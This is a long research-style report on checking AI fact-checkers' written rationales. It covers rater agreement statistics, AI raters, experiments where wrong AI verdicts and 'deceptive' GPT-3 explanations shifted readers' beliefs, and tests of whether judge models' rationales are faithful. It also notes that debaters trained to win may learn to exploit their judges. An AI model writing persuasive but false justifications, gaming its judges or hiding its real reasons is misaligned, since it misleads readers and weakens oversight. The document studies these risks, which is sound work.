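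Any agreement coefficient needs a confidence interval. When the raters each accepted 95 rationales, the 95% interval for kappa runs from roughly 0 to 0.8, so their agreement could be close to chance or quite good. With 50 acceptances each, it runs from 0.79 to 0.97. Some researchers include the interval in their requirement for agreement. *Inter- and intra-observer reliability of clinical movement-control tests for marines* required the lower end to exceed 0.2, a low bar that the raters with 95 acceptances each would still fail.

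### Where the usual thresholds come from

Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. Krippendorff and co-workers had adopted these limits for a 1969 study of violence on television. The book says the choice of limit should depend on the consequences of a wrong conclusion, but papers that quote the numbers often omit this condition.

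The other common scale comes from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. It calls agreement slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch offered these bands to help discuss an example, the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. *Reliability of a White Striping Scoring System*, a study of turkey meat, repeats this warning and adds that how to interpret the values depends on the field.

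Other authors set different thresholds. *Classification of distal radius fractures in children* compares three scales, and a kappa of 0.37 is "fair" on Landis and Koch's but "poor" on the other two. DebateCV's 0.71 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but supports only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. Liu and colleagues use a minimum of 0.60, from a 2012 article by Mary McHugh, and mention that many texts argue for 0.80.

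These thresholds are all conventions, and their labels make them sound more informative than they are. None was calculated from how often raters with that level of agreement are right. Whether 0.71 is enough depends on what the ratings will be used for.

### From agreement to accuracy

Under simple assumptions, kappa reveals how accurate the raters are. Suppose half the rationales are sound and half are flawed, each rater judges any rationale correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². Chance agreement is one half, so

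κ = 2[p² + (1 − p)²] − 1 = (2p − 1)².

Turned around, p = (1 + √κ) / 2. If three such raters vote, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³.

| Kappa | Accuracy of each rater | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67% | 75% |
| 0.40 | 82% | 91% |
| 0.60 | 89% | 96% |
| 0.71 | 92% | 98% |
| 0.80 | 95% | 99% |

Even a kappa of 0.12, the level of G-Defense's readability ratings, would mean that individual ratings contain some information. A majority of seven such raters would be right about 84% of the time. But a researcher who needs to be right about each rationale would have to recruit many raters, and would do better to improve the question they answer.

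The table doesn't apply directly to either system's published ratings, because the raters used three- or five-point scales and gave some answers far more often than others. Kappa depends heavily on the share of rationales that are flawed. Two raters who are each 95% accurate reach a kappa of 0.81 when half the rationales are flawed, but only 0.45 when 5% are. Adding flawed rationales until they make up half the sample is therefore a good way to make kappa interpretable.

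### When raters share an error

The more serious assumption is that errors are independent. As with juries, an argument that fools one rater may well fool the others.

Suppose 50 of 100 rationales defend wrong verdicts, and 20 of those are so persuasive that every rater accepts them. On the other 80 rationales, each rater is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. Two raters will then agree on about 92 rationales, and their kappa will be 0.82, which counts as "almost perfect" agreement. The formula would put each rater's accuracy at about 95%, but it is actually 76%. A majority of three is right 79% of the time, and adding more raters cannot raise this above 80%, because they all accept the same 20 of the 50 wrong verdicts.

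AI raters have shown this pattern on real debate responses. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026), six leading models from three companies rated short debate speeches on criteria such as relevance and quality. Their scores were highly correlated, especially within a company, averaging 0.84 between two Claude models and 0.77 between two GPT models. In one debate, a system was supposed to challenge a user who said the Earth is round, but it also argued that the Earth is round. The competition's official annotators failed the response on all four criteria, but all six models passed it on all four.

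The models did worst on quality. By the official labels, 24% of the responses met this criterion, so random approvals would have been right about 24% of the time. The six models' approvals were right only 15% to 18% of the time. The models may have understood "quality" differently from the annotators, but that would also be a shared error. Miyaguchi and Johnston tried a statistical model that discounted agreement between related raters, but it brought the estimates of each rater's accuracy only slightly closer to the official scores.

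High agreement shows that raters are responding to the same thing in a rationale, which might be the strength of the evidence or the fluency of the argument. To tell which, researchers need items whose answers they already know, or raters who haven't seen the argument.

### How closely human fact-checkers agree

Any required level of agreement must also be one that people can reach. Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured agreement on AVeriTeC's verdicts by having a second set of annotators repeat the work on 100 claims. Agreement was 0.619 on a version of kappa that assumes chance agreement of one in four, because there are four labels. That corresponds to the same label on about 71% of claims. Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for most claims being "refuted", was 0.503.

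If annotators' errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, 71% agreement would mean each annotator was right about 84% of the time. DebateCV was 83.4% accurate with human-collected evidence. The final labels are probably more accurate than a single annotator's, since a second person had to reach the same verdict from the collected evidence. Even so, some of DebateCV's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

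AVeriTeC's agreement is probably higher than it would be for claims in general, for two reasons. About a quarter of the claims needed a second round because the first two verdicts differed, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded those whose verdicts still differed after it. The annotators who searched for evidence also worked from the published fact-check, so two people could agree because they had read the same article.

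Fact-checking organisations can differ in much the same way. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*, summarise three comparisons.

| Organisations | Overlapping fact-checks | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and Fact Checker, 2013–2016 | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| Five Brazilian organisations, 2022 | 142 | 97 (68%) |
| Snopes and PolitiFact, 2016–2022 | 749 | 521 (70%) |

The figure for Snopes and PolitiFact depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found only one conflict among the 749 claims after adjusting for minor differences in ratings. Some differences come from how an organisation reads a claim. According to *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023), PolitiFact once rated a claim "Mostly False" because it took "anyone" to mean "any American". Careful checkers could similarly disagree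 about the word "urban" in the claim about Nigeria.

Agreement on whether a claim is true or misleading can be higher still. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at social media posts to which users had replied with links to professional fact-checks. When a post had several links, the verdicts agreed 97.9% of the time on average, though some links may have led to the same article. Professional verdicts agreed with those of Community Notes volunteers on 80.2% of posts.

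These percentages need the same correction for chance as ratings of rationales. Professional fact-checkers mostly choose doubtful claims, and only 8.0% of the 118,112 verdicts in the FACTors collection are "true", according to *Fact-check?* (2026). Two organisations that assigned "true" at random at this rate would agree 85% of the time on whether a claim was true. The imbalance comes from how organisations select claims. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, rated 73.7% of its claims true.

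The agreement people can reach also depends on the question. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), two experts labelled how chatbots replied when users challenged them. Their kappa was 0.91 on whether a reply contained an apology, but only 0.54 on whether the chatbot had maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. Merging these four categories into two raised kappa to 0.67. A requirement of 0.8 is realistic for a narrow question about a rationale, such as whether it credits an argument to the wrong side, but AVeriTeC's annotators did not reach that level when giving four-way verdicts on real claims.

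### How many rationales to check

Agreement between raters can't make up for a small sample. If raters check n randomly chosen rationales and find no fault, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true fault rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 5.8% for 50 rationales. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 rationales without a fault, 2% takes 149 and 1% takes 299. Having more people rate the same 50 rationales makes each judgement more reliable but doesn't lower the limit, because the faults may be in rationales that nobody checked.

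The calculation assumes that raters notice every fault. If they notice only 60%, finding none in 50 rationales is compatible with a true fault rate of nearly 10%. Researchers can estimate how many faults raters miss by planting some, but the estimate is imprecise if they plant only a few. If raters catch 20 of 25 planted faults, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from 59% to 93%, compared with 71% to 87% if they catch 80 of 100.

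### When an AI rater can replace a person

Human ratings at this scale are expensive, so researchers would like language models to do some of the rating. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviews 134 studies that used AI raters in medicine. Where measured, their agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied widely between tasks. The review also lists known biases, including a preference for longer answers and too much credit for fluent but weak reasoning. Both would be serious problems in rating debate rationales.

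Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each rater in turn and compares, for every item, how well the AI's rating and that person's rating match those of the remaining raters. Suppose Anna is left out. The AI matches the others at least as well as she does on 85% of items, and she matches them at least as well as the AI does on 90%, so the AI falls short by 5 percentage points. Calderon and colleagues allow some shortfall because the AI is cheaper, and they set the allowance at 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained raters and 10 for crowd workers. The AI beats Anna if its shortfall is significantly smaller than the allowance, and it passes the test if it beats at least half of the raters.

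On nine of their ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. But success on one question didn't carry over to others about the same text. When models rated news summaries, most passed on coherence and relevance and failed on fluency and consistency. Consistency, which means that the summary agrees with its source, is the closest of these qualities to a rationale's faithfulness to the debate. So an AI that passes a test on rating how well a rationale reads needs a separate test before it rates faithfulness.

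*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the test, also works when different people have rated different items. It draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the AI's, and recalculates alpha. Disagreement, measured as 1 − α, may rise by at most 10%. If the human ratings alone have an alpha of 0.70, the mixed ratings must have an alpha significantly above 0.67.

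AI raters passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each model used the prompt that suited it best. None passed on a dataset about persuasion. Omar and colleagues recommend using about 100 items and human agreement of at least 0.2. Below 0.1, even an AI that answered at random sometimes passed, because there was little human agreement for its answers to lower. Most of G-Defense's alphas would be too low for the test to be very informative.

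The test tracked accuracy on a set of images with known labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, people were right about 94% of the time on these images. Both tests use human ratings as the standard, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the AI limits any such test. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the answers are categories, the highest-scoring possible AI rater always predicts the majority vote. If a persuasive rationale fools most people, an AI that judges it correctly therefore gets a lower score.

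Comparing kappas alone can also be misleading. On the four-way question in Alnasser and colleagues' study, the AI rater's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, about the same as the 0.54 between the two experts. But when both experts agreed on a reply, the AI matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four categories into two raised this to 85.2%.

### A validation plan

Suppose an organisation wants to publish the rationales of a checker like DebateCV. It could proceed as follows.

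1. Draw 300 rationales at random from the checker's output on claims with well-established labels. Add 100 that defend wrong verdicts. The checker's own mistakes on other claims are the best source. If there are too few, a model can write rationales for wrong labels from real debates, much as DebateCV's Corrector wrote them for right ones.
2. Agree on the instructions using separate material. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, did this for summaries of Italian tax rulings. Two tax lawyers wrote guidelines on one set of rulings, then annotated another 50, 20 of which they both annotated without seeing each other's answers.
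3. Give three groups of raters different material. The *evidence group* sees the claim, the sources and the rationale. These raters say whether the verdict is right, whether each source contains what the rationale attributes to it, and whether the conclusion follows. The *transcript group* sees the debate and the rationale, and marks any argument that the rationale invents, omits or credits to the wrong side. The *control group* sees the claim and the sources but no rationale, and gives its own verdicts on the 100 planted claims and on 100 that the checker got right.
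4. Have three people in each group rate every item. Don't tell them which system wrote the rationales, how many verdicts are wrong or what anyone else answered.
5. For each question, report the counts, a coefficient with its interval, and agreement on rejections. Calculate kappa or alpha for the verdict question on the balanced set of 200. Keep disputed items in the results. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* removed cases on which reviewers conflicted before analysing accuracy, but in a study of rationales that would discard many of the hard ones.

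The control group is there to detect shared error. If it gives a different verdict from the checker's on 85 of the 100 planted claims, while the evidence group rejects only 60, the rationales have probably misled the evidence group on about 25 claims. The evidence group's alpha could still be high.

The plan requires about 3,000 ratings, or 500 hours of work at ten minutes each. The transcript group's task is the most promising one for an AI rater because it involves comparing two texts. If the AI passed the alternative annotator test on 100 rationales that included planted misreports, it could rate the other 300 and save about 150 hours. None of the groups tests whether the rationales are faithful to the decision.

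How good the results need to be depends on the use. The levels below are examples, and an organisation with more to lose from an error should set them higher.

| Use | Main danger | Agreement on the balanced set | Random rationales without a fault | Planted wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns a fault that keeps recurring | Kappa of at least 0.6 | 59, for a fault rate below 5% | The majority rejects at least 80 of 100 |
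| Published rationales | A reader relies on a single bad one | Kappa of at least 0.8 | 299, for a fault rate below 1% | The majority rejects at least 95 of 100 |
| Oversight | Debaters learn which arguments get past the judges | No level is sufficient | Little use, since ordinary debates aren't the main danger | The rejection rate doesn't fall as the debaters train |

Training data can tolerate scattered faults. Five unrelated slips in 100 examples probably do less harm than five that all make a weak argument sound decisive, so raters should also record what kind of fault they find. For published rationales, an editor could make up for somewhat lower agreement by reviewing every case on which the raters disagree.

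For oversight, the planted verdicts should come from a different source. The debaters should be trained to win, and the judges should be people who can't easily check the answer themselves, but the researchers should be able to. With 200 wrong answers at each stage of training, a fall in the judges' rejection rate from 80% to 70% would be statistically significant. It would suggest that the debaters are learning to exploit the judges, even if the judges agree with one another more.

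## Experiments on what rationales do to readers' beliefs

Someone using a fact-checker reads a finished verdict with its rationale and decides whether to believe it, whereas people in the judging experiments had to settle a dispute themselves. To study this, researchers take claims they know to be true or false, show them to readers with and without the rationale, and count how often the readers judge them correctly. The most useful of these experiments include wrong verdicts, which DebateCV's rating studies left out.

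### Readers of ED2D's debates

Han and colleagues ran such an experiment with ED2D, their system in which two teams of AI debaters argue over a news claim. They divided 200 native English speakers into two cohorts of 100. One cohort saw only claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and the other saw only claims it had misjudged. In each cohort, 25 people saw the claim alone, 25 also saw ED2D's verdict with the full debate transcript and retrieved evidence, 25 saw the Snopes article instead, and 25 saw both. Each person judged ten true and ten false claims. The researchers warned everyone that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable, and paid a bonus for accurate answers.

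The table shows how often readers were right.

| What readers saw | False claims, ED2D right | False claims, ED2D wrong | True claims, ED2D right | True claims, ED2D wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 63.6% | 59.6% | 67.4% | 68.8% |
| ED2D's verdict and debate | 80.4% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 52.0% |
| Snopes article | 85.6% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 82.8% |
| Both | 88.0% | 68.0% | 92.4% | 75.6% |

ED2D's debates raised readers' accuracy by 17 points on false claims and 14 on true ones when ED2D was right, and lowered it by 18 and 17 points when it was wrong. Han and colleagues describe the correct debates as about as persuasive as expert fact-checks, though people who read the Snopes fact-checks scored 5 to 8 points higher. The benchmark favored Snopes by treating its verdicts as the truth, so its articles could not be counted as wrong.

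Reading a wrong debate made people less accurate even when they also read a good Snopes article. On false claims, people who read both were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% for people who read only Snopes. Those who read both still did better than people who had read nothing.

Readers also rated their belief in each claim and their willingness to share it, from 1 to 7. When ED2D wrongly rejected true claims, average belief fell from 4.28 to 2.95 and willingness to share from 3.95 to 3.07. When it wrongly endorsed false claims, belief rose from 3.80 to 4.44 and willingness to share from 3.09 to 3.55. Debates that reached the wrong verdict lowered accuracy most on claims about politics and entertainment.

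Afterwards, some people from the cohort with correct verdicts judged ten new claims with no help. Those who had read ED2D's debates were right 75.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those who had read nothing. Han and colleagues suggest that reading the debates taught people to reason better about claims. The figures need some caution, because the paper gives Snopes readers an overall score of 78.6%, although their scores on true and false claims average 81.6%. Three of the other scores don't correspond to a whole number of right answers from 25 people. Nobody gave the new claims to people who had read debates with wrong verdicts, so it is unknown whether those readers became worse at judging.

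### The net effect

Whether ED2D helps readers overall depends on how often it is right. It correctly judged 203 of the benchmark's 252 false claims, or 80.6%. Weighting the two cohorts by that share gives

expected accuracy with ED2D = 0.806 × 80.4% + 0.194 × 42.0% ≈ 73%,

expected accuracy without it = 0.806 × 63.6% + 0.194 × 59.6% ≈ 63%.

So ED2D adds about 10 points on false claims. On true claims, where ED2D was right 146 times out of 196, the same calculation gives 74% with ED2D and 68% without it.

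A right verdict on a false claim improves readers' beliefs by 16.8 points and a wrong one worsens them by 17.6, so the benefit disappears if the system is right only 51% of the time. On true claims, it disappears at 55%. In a 2024 experiment, DeVerna and colleagues gave people ChatGPT's fact-checks of political headlines. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), ChatGPT recognised 90% of the false headlines but was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% false. Counting "unsure" as an error, it was right 52% of the time, which is near the level where the benefit can disappear. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that these fact-checks did not significantly improve readers' ability to tell true headlines from false ones. That study also tested a chatbot that could search the web, which did help readers, though its wrong verdicts still changed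 their beliefs.

ED2D barely changes expected accuracy for readers who already have a Snopes article. On false claims, accuracy is 84.7% with the article alone and 84.1% with both. On true claims, it is 87.3% with the article alone and 88.1% with both. A wrong debate can still do harm when readers have the article, although a right one has little to add.

These estimates are rough because each percentage in the table comes from only 25 people, who gave about 250 answers in total. Even if the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the 10-point gain would run from about 4 to 17 points, and the break-even point could be anywhere from 34% to 68%. The true uncertainty is larger because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

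Because ED2D's experiment used separate cohorts, each reader saw a system that was always right or always wrong, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve. A real user would see mostly right verdicts and some wrong ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who learn the true answers adjust how much they rely on an AI adviser. ED2D's readers could have noticed some errors from their own knowledge, and a reader who spotted several would have had good reason to distrust the rest. In ordinary use, a wrong verdict would come after a run of right ones, so each error could mislead readers more than the experiment suggests. However, reliance in the 2026 study was often high from the first question, which leaves less room for trust to grow. Showing a single cohort a mix of verdicts, about 80% of them right, would test whether errors mislead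 readers more in ordinary use.

### Wrong labels with and without reasons

The ED2D experiment doesn't separate the effect of the debate from that of the verdict, because nobody saw the verdict alone. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, compared verdicts with and without short explanations. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then showed them an AI system's feedback and let them revise each rating. About half the participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while the others also saw an explanation. Around half of the feedback was wrong.

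For each headline, GPT-3, an early language model, wrote reasons for both labels by completing "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." Danry and colleagues call a reason for the wrong label *deceptive*, though the model was only following its prompt.

Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Most of the effect came from the label, so if ED2D's debates work similarly, much of their effect on readers may come from the verdict at the end.

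Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. People who already lean towards the truth have more room to move away from it than towards it, so this difference does not necessarily mean that falsehoods are easier to argue for. Danry and colleagues also did not plan this comparison in advance.

Readers resisted some bad arguments. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were less convincing when the stated reason, even if true, wouldn't establish the conclusion. For true headlines, the corresponding difference was not significant. People who scored well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were no better protected. In the preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline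 were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. (The preprint also tested trivia, but one of its example items is mislabelled. It counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive.)

The researchers selected GPT-3's best explanations, so the experiment tested polished arguments from a weak model. Current models can write better ones without selection.

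### Showing both sides

An obvious remedy is to also give readers the case against the verdict. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people and an early version of ChatGPT. Each person judged 20 claims. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia, aiming to make them hard to check. Sixteen people saw each type of display. The two-sided display gave one paragraph arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false, with no verdict. This was close to double consultancy, since neither side answered the other.

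*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reused the idea with a newer model, DeepSeek R1, and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The study recruited 125 people who had finished high school but would struggle to solve the problems. Each person judged eight of the model's answers, four of them wrong. One display included the *reasoning trace*, the text the model produces while working towards an answer.

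The table shows the share of judgements that were correct when the AI was right and when it was wrong. For Si and colleagues' displays, "AI right" and "AI wrong" mean that the one-sided explanation of the same claim was right or wrong.

| What readers saw | Si and colleagues, AI right | Si and colleagues, AI wrong | Palod and colleagues, AI right | Palod and colleagues, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
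| No explanation | 61% | 49% | 60% | 46% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 68% | 53% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% | – | – |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | – | – |
| Reasoning trace | – | – | 75% | 46% |
| Summary of the trace | – | – | 66% | 49% |

In both studies, readers shown a two-sided display caught more of the AI's errors than readers shown a one-sided explanation, but they accepted fewer of its right answers. Which display is better depends on how often the AI is right. In Si and colleagues' data, readers were 14 points more accurate with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided display when the AI was right, and 21 points less accurate when it was wrong. The one-sided explanation therefore gives higher average accuracy if the AI is right more than 60% of the time, and ChatGPT was right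 on 78% of the claims. As AI checkers improve, one-sided explanations will look better on average, even though readers remain poor at noticing the remaining errors.

The results of Palod and colleagues don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided display truly helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Readers of the full reasoning trace were as accurate overall as readers of the two-sided display, at 60.4%. The summary also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though its effects were smaller. With 25 people per display, these differences are too small to rank the displays with confidence.

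According to their comments, Si and colleagues' participants chose the side that seemed stronger in 42% of cases. In another 27%, they noticed that both sides supported the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was given. A more capable model would give fewer such clues. ChatGPT could already invent a convincing detail. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The paragraph against it gave his real rank, fifth, while the paragraph for it repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia. A reader without the source could not tell which was right.

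ED2D's transcripts also contain arguments for both sides, yet they misled readers when the verdict was wrong. One likely reason is that the transcripts declare a winner. Si and colleagues' two-sided display left that decision to the reader. Palod and colleagues showed the AI's answer with arguments for and against it, but didn't say which were stronger. Researchers could test this explanation by showing people the same ED2D transcripts without the judges' decision. If accuracy on the misjudged claims recovered, a fact-checker could show the debate first and its verdict only after the reader had answered.

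### Showing the evidence

In Si and colleagues' experiment, retrieved passages did about as well as two-sided arguments, but readers took about two and a half minutes per claim with passages, compared with one minute with an explanation. Adding an explanation to the passages did not change how long readers took or make them better at catching errors.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a larger difference. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, 30% of which were wrong. People saw the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an AI-written explanation. Overall accuracy was similar (85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, respectively), and people were fastest with the explanation. But people with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the details, though only 70% were correct. The published averages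 imply that they accepted about 60% of the wrong details, compared with 26% for people with the article and 19% for people with the paragraphs.

Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was right or wrong, but they prompted the model to justify the answer. The model sometimes produced objections anyway, and the researchers kept them. DebateCV's Corrector is similarly instructed to justify a label chosen beforehand. Readers who mistake such a justification for an independent check will trust it too much.

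Explanations did less harm when the evidence was easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents a click away. Half the verdicts were wrong. People accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Explanations made no significant difference to reliance. People accepted 39% of the wrong verdicts when given an explanation of the verdict, 32% when given an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and 36% when given neither. Almost everyone opened at least some of the evidence, but only 55% to 57% of those with an explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one.

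This is encouraging for fact-checkers that show their sources, but the setting made caution easy. People could choose "do more research" instead of accepting the verdict, without penalty. They also knew that the documents were reasonably reliable, which they would have to judge for themselves outside an experiment. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, likewise found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Visible inconsistencies in an explanation did too, but explanations in general increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

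### Why persuasion and high ratings don't validate a rationale

A rationale helps readers tell right verdicts from wrong ones only if it increases acceptance of the right ones more. ED2D's debates didn't do this. On false claims, they raised agreement with right verdicts by 16.8 points (from 63.6% to 80.4%) and with wrong verdicts by 17.6 points (from 40.4% to 58.0%). On true claims, agreement rose by 13.8 points for right verdicts and 16.8 for wrong ones. Readers still agreed more often with right verdicts, but people who had seen only the claim did too, so prior knowledge can explain the difference. ED2D improved average accuracy because it made readers more likely to agree with its verdicts, most of which were right.

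Seeing ED2D's debate about a false claim makes readers more likely to agree with its verdict, but it doesn't make their agreement a better sign that the verdict is right. Suppose an editor publishes each verdict on a false claim only if one reader agrees with it. Readers who have seen the debate will disagree with 42% of the wrong verdicts. Readers who judge the claim without seeing the debate will disagree with 60% of them, but also with more of the right ones. About 85% of the published verdicts will be right if readers see the debate, and 87% if they don't.

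A study that uses only correct verdicts can't detect this problem. If the ED2D experiment had included only its first cohort, it would have shown that the system made readers more accurate on both true and false claims. The comparison of DebateCV's rationales with HerO's has the same limitation.

The explanation that readers rate most helpful can also be the one that misleads them most. Palod and colleagues asked readers whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided explanation was rated highest, with 83% of responses favourable, although a different model had written it after the answer was finished. The reasoning trace was rated lowest, at 57%. When readers called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time, compared with 36% and 67% when they called a trace unhelpful. A developer who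 chose the highest-rated display would have picked the one that led readers to accept the largest share of wrong answers, 58%.

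## Tests of whether a rationale reflects how the verdict was reached

Reading a rationale can't show whether it reflects how the judge model reached its verdict. A model that leaned towards "supported" from the start could write the same rationale as one persuaded by the debate, and agreement among readers wouldn't reveal the difference.

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three AI raters read models' explanations of denied requests and scored them for correct reasons. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but their scores separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones hardly better than guessing (0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). One rater did much better on a different question, scoring 0.97 at judging whether changing exactly the facts an explanation named would get the request allowed.

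One way to test whether a rationale reflects how the verdict was reached is to change the stated reason and see whether the verdict changes too. Researchers can run this test on a judge model because they can give the same judge an edited copy of the debate.

### Changing what the judge reads

| Change | Counts for faithfulness | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or alter the argument the rationale cites | The verdict changes, or the judge becomes less confident | Nothing changes, or deleting an argument the rationale ignores has a larger effect |
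| Swap the order of the debaters | The verdict stays the same | The verdict changes, and the rationale mentions only evidence |
| Withhold the transcript | The verdict changes | The verdict stays the same, although the rationale credits the debate |
| Start the judge's reasoning with a flawed step | The judge follows the step to its conclusion, or explains what is wrong with it | The judge seems to accept the step, then gives a verdict that contradicts it |

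All four tests need a repeat run with nothing changed, because models sometimes switch answers anyway. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) puts the rate of these switches at 1% to 5%.

The most direct test is to delete the cited argument and see whether the verdict changes, but it can stay the same if another good reason remains. The judge in the Nigerian debate might rely on both the age of the 36% figure and the newer estimate of 52%. Researchers should therefore delete the cited arguments one at a time and then together. They can also edit a detail, such as changing "2008" to "2019", which should make the 36% figure more persuasive if the judge really objected to the date.

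Elasky and colleagues ran a similar test by leaving out the rebuttals. This rarely affected the judges that benefited from debate, so if one of those judges credits a rebuttal in its rationale, it probably didn't need that rebuttal to reach its verdict. But for the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, adding the rebuttals changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting a solution to approving it, without improving its score. Because they removed the same part of every debate, whether or not the judge had cited it, the results don't show whether any particular rationale was faithful. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have deleted the specific argument that a debate judge cited.

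A more common test is to swap the order of the arguments. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave AI judges an argument for each side in 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Reversing the order substantially affected individual verdicts. Rahman and colleagues found that speaking order affected GPT-4o's judgments of debates more than those of the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), Llama 3 70B generally got worse at ranking arguments when the researchers shuffled them, even though the links between arguments and replies stayed the same.

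If a verdict depends on who spoke first, a rationale that cites only evidence is incomplete at best. A verdict that stays the same when the order is reversed is weaker evidence that the rationale is complete, since it rules out only one hidden influence. Still, a developer could have every debate judged in both orders and send the cases where the verdicts differ to a person.

People who judge the same debate twice remember their first judgment, so tests on human judges have to compare groups. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. Changes such as added jargon or fallacious reasoning moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, although the evidence in the story was the same. Some of these judges must have decided partly on rhetoric, but we can't tell from the experiment which ones. The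 judges were also right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap may not be due to order alone, because the same side always spoke first in each of the four stories and some stories may have been harder.

A cruder test is to withhold the transcript and check whether the judge reaches the same verdict. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates, so it must have reached the same correct verdict with and without the debate in at least 75% of cases. Its rationales in those cases could still be faithful if it had worked out the same arguments itself. A judge may also follow other judges' votes while citing those judges' reasons. Shu's control, which showed judges only the votes, produced most of the convergence that full debate did.

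### Planting a flawed step

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) is the largest test of the fourth kind. It tests *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For each of 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code, law and the review of scientific papers, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed piece of reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Han, Lee and Do inserted it at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, let the model continue, and compared the result with a normal run.

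A model counts as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

1. In the normal run, its reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion.
2. In the altered run they do too, and if the model abandons the planted reasoning, it identifies what was wrong with it.
3. The planted reasoning changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

For the Nigerian claim, the planted step might be "36% is the latest available figure". A judge passes if it then answers "refuted", even though that verdict is wrong, and fails if it agrees with the planted step but still answers "supported", which is the correct verdict.

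Under the third condition, the formula counts a judge as unfaithful if it spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original verdict, because the verdict hasn't changed. That seems too strict, since the judge's text still explains its verdict. However, most failures came from breaking the second condition, typically when a model changed course without saying why.

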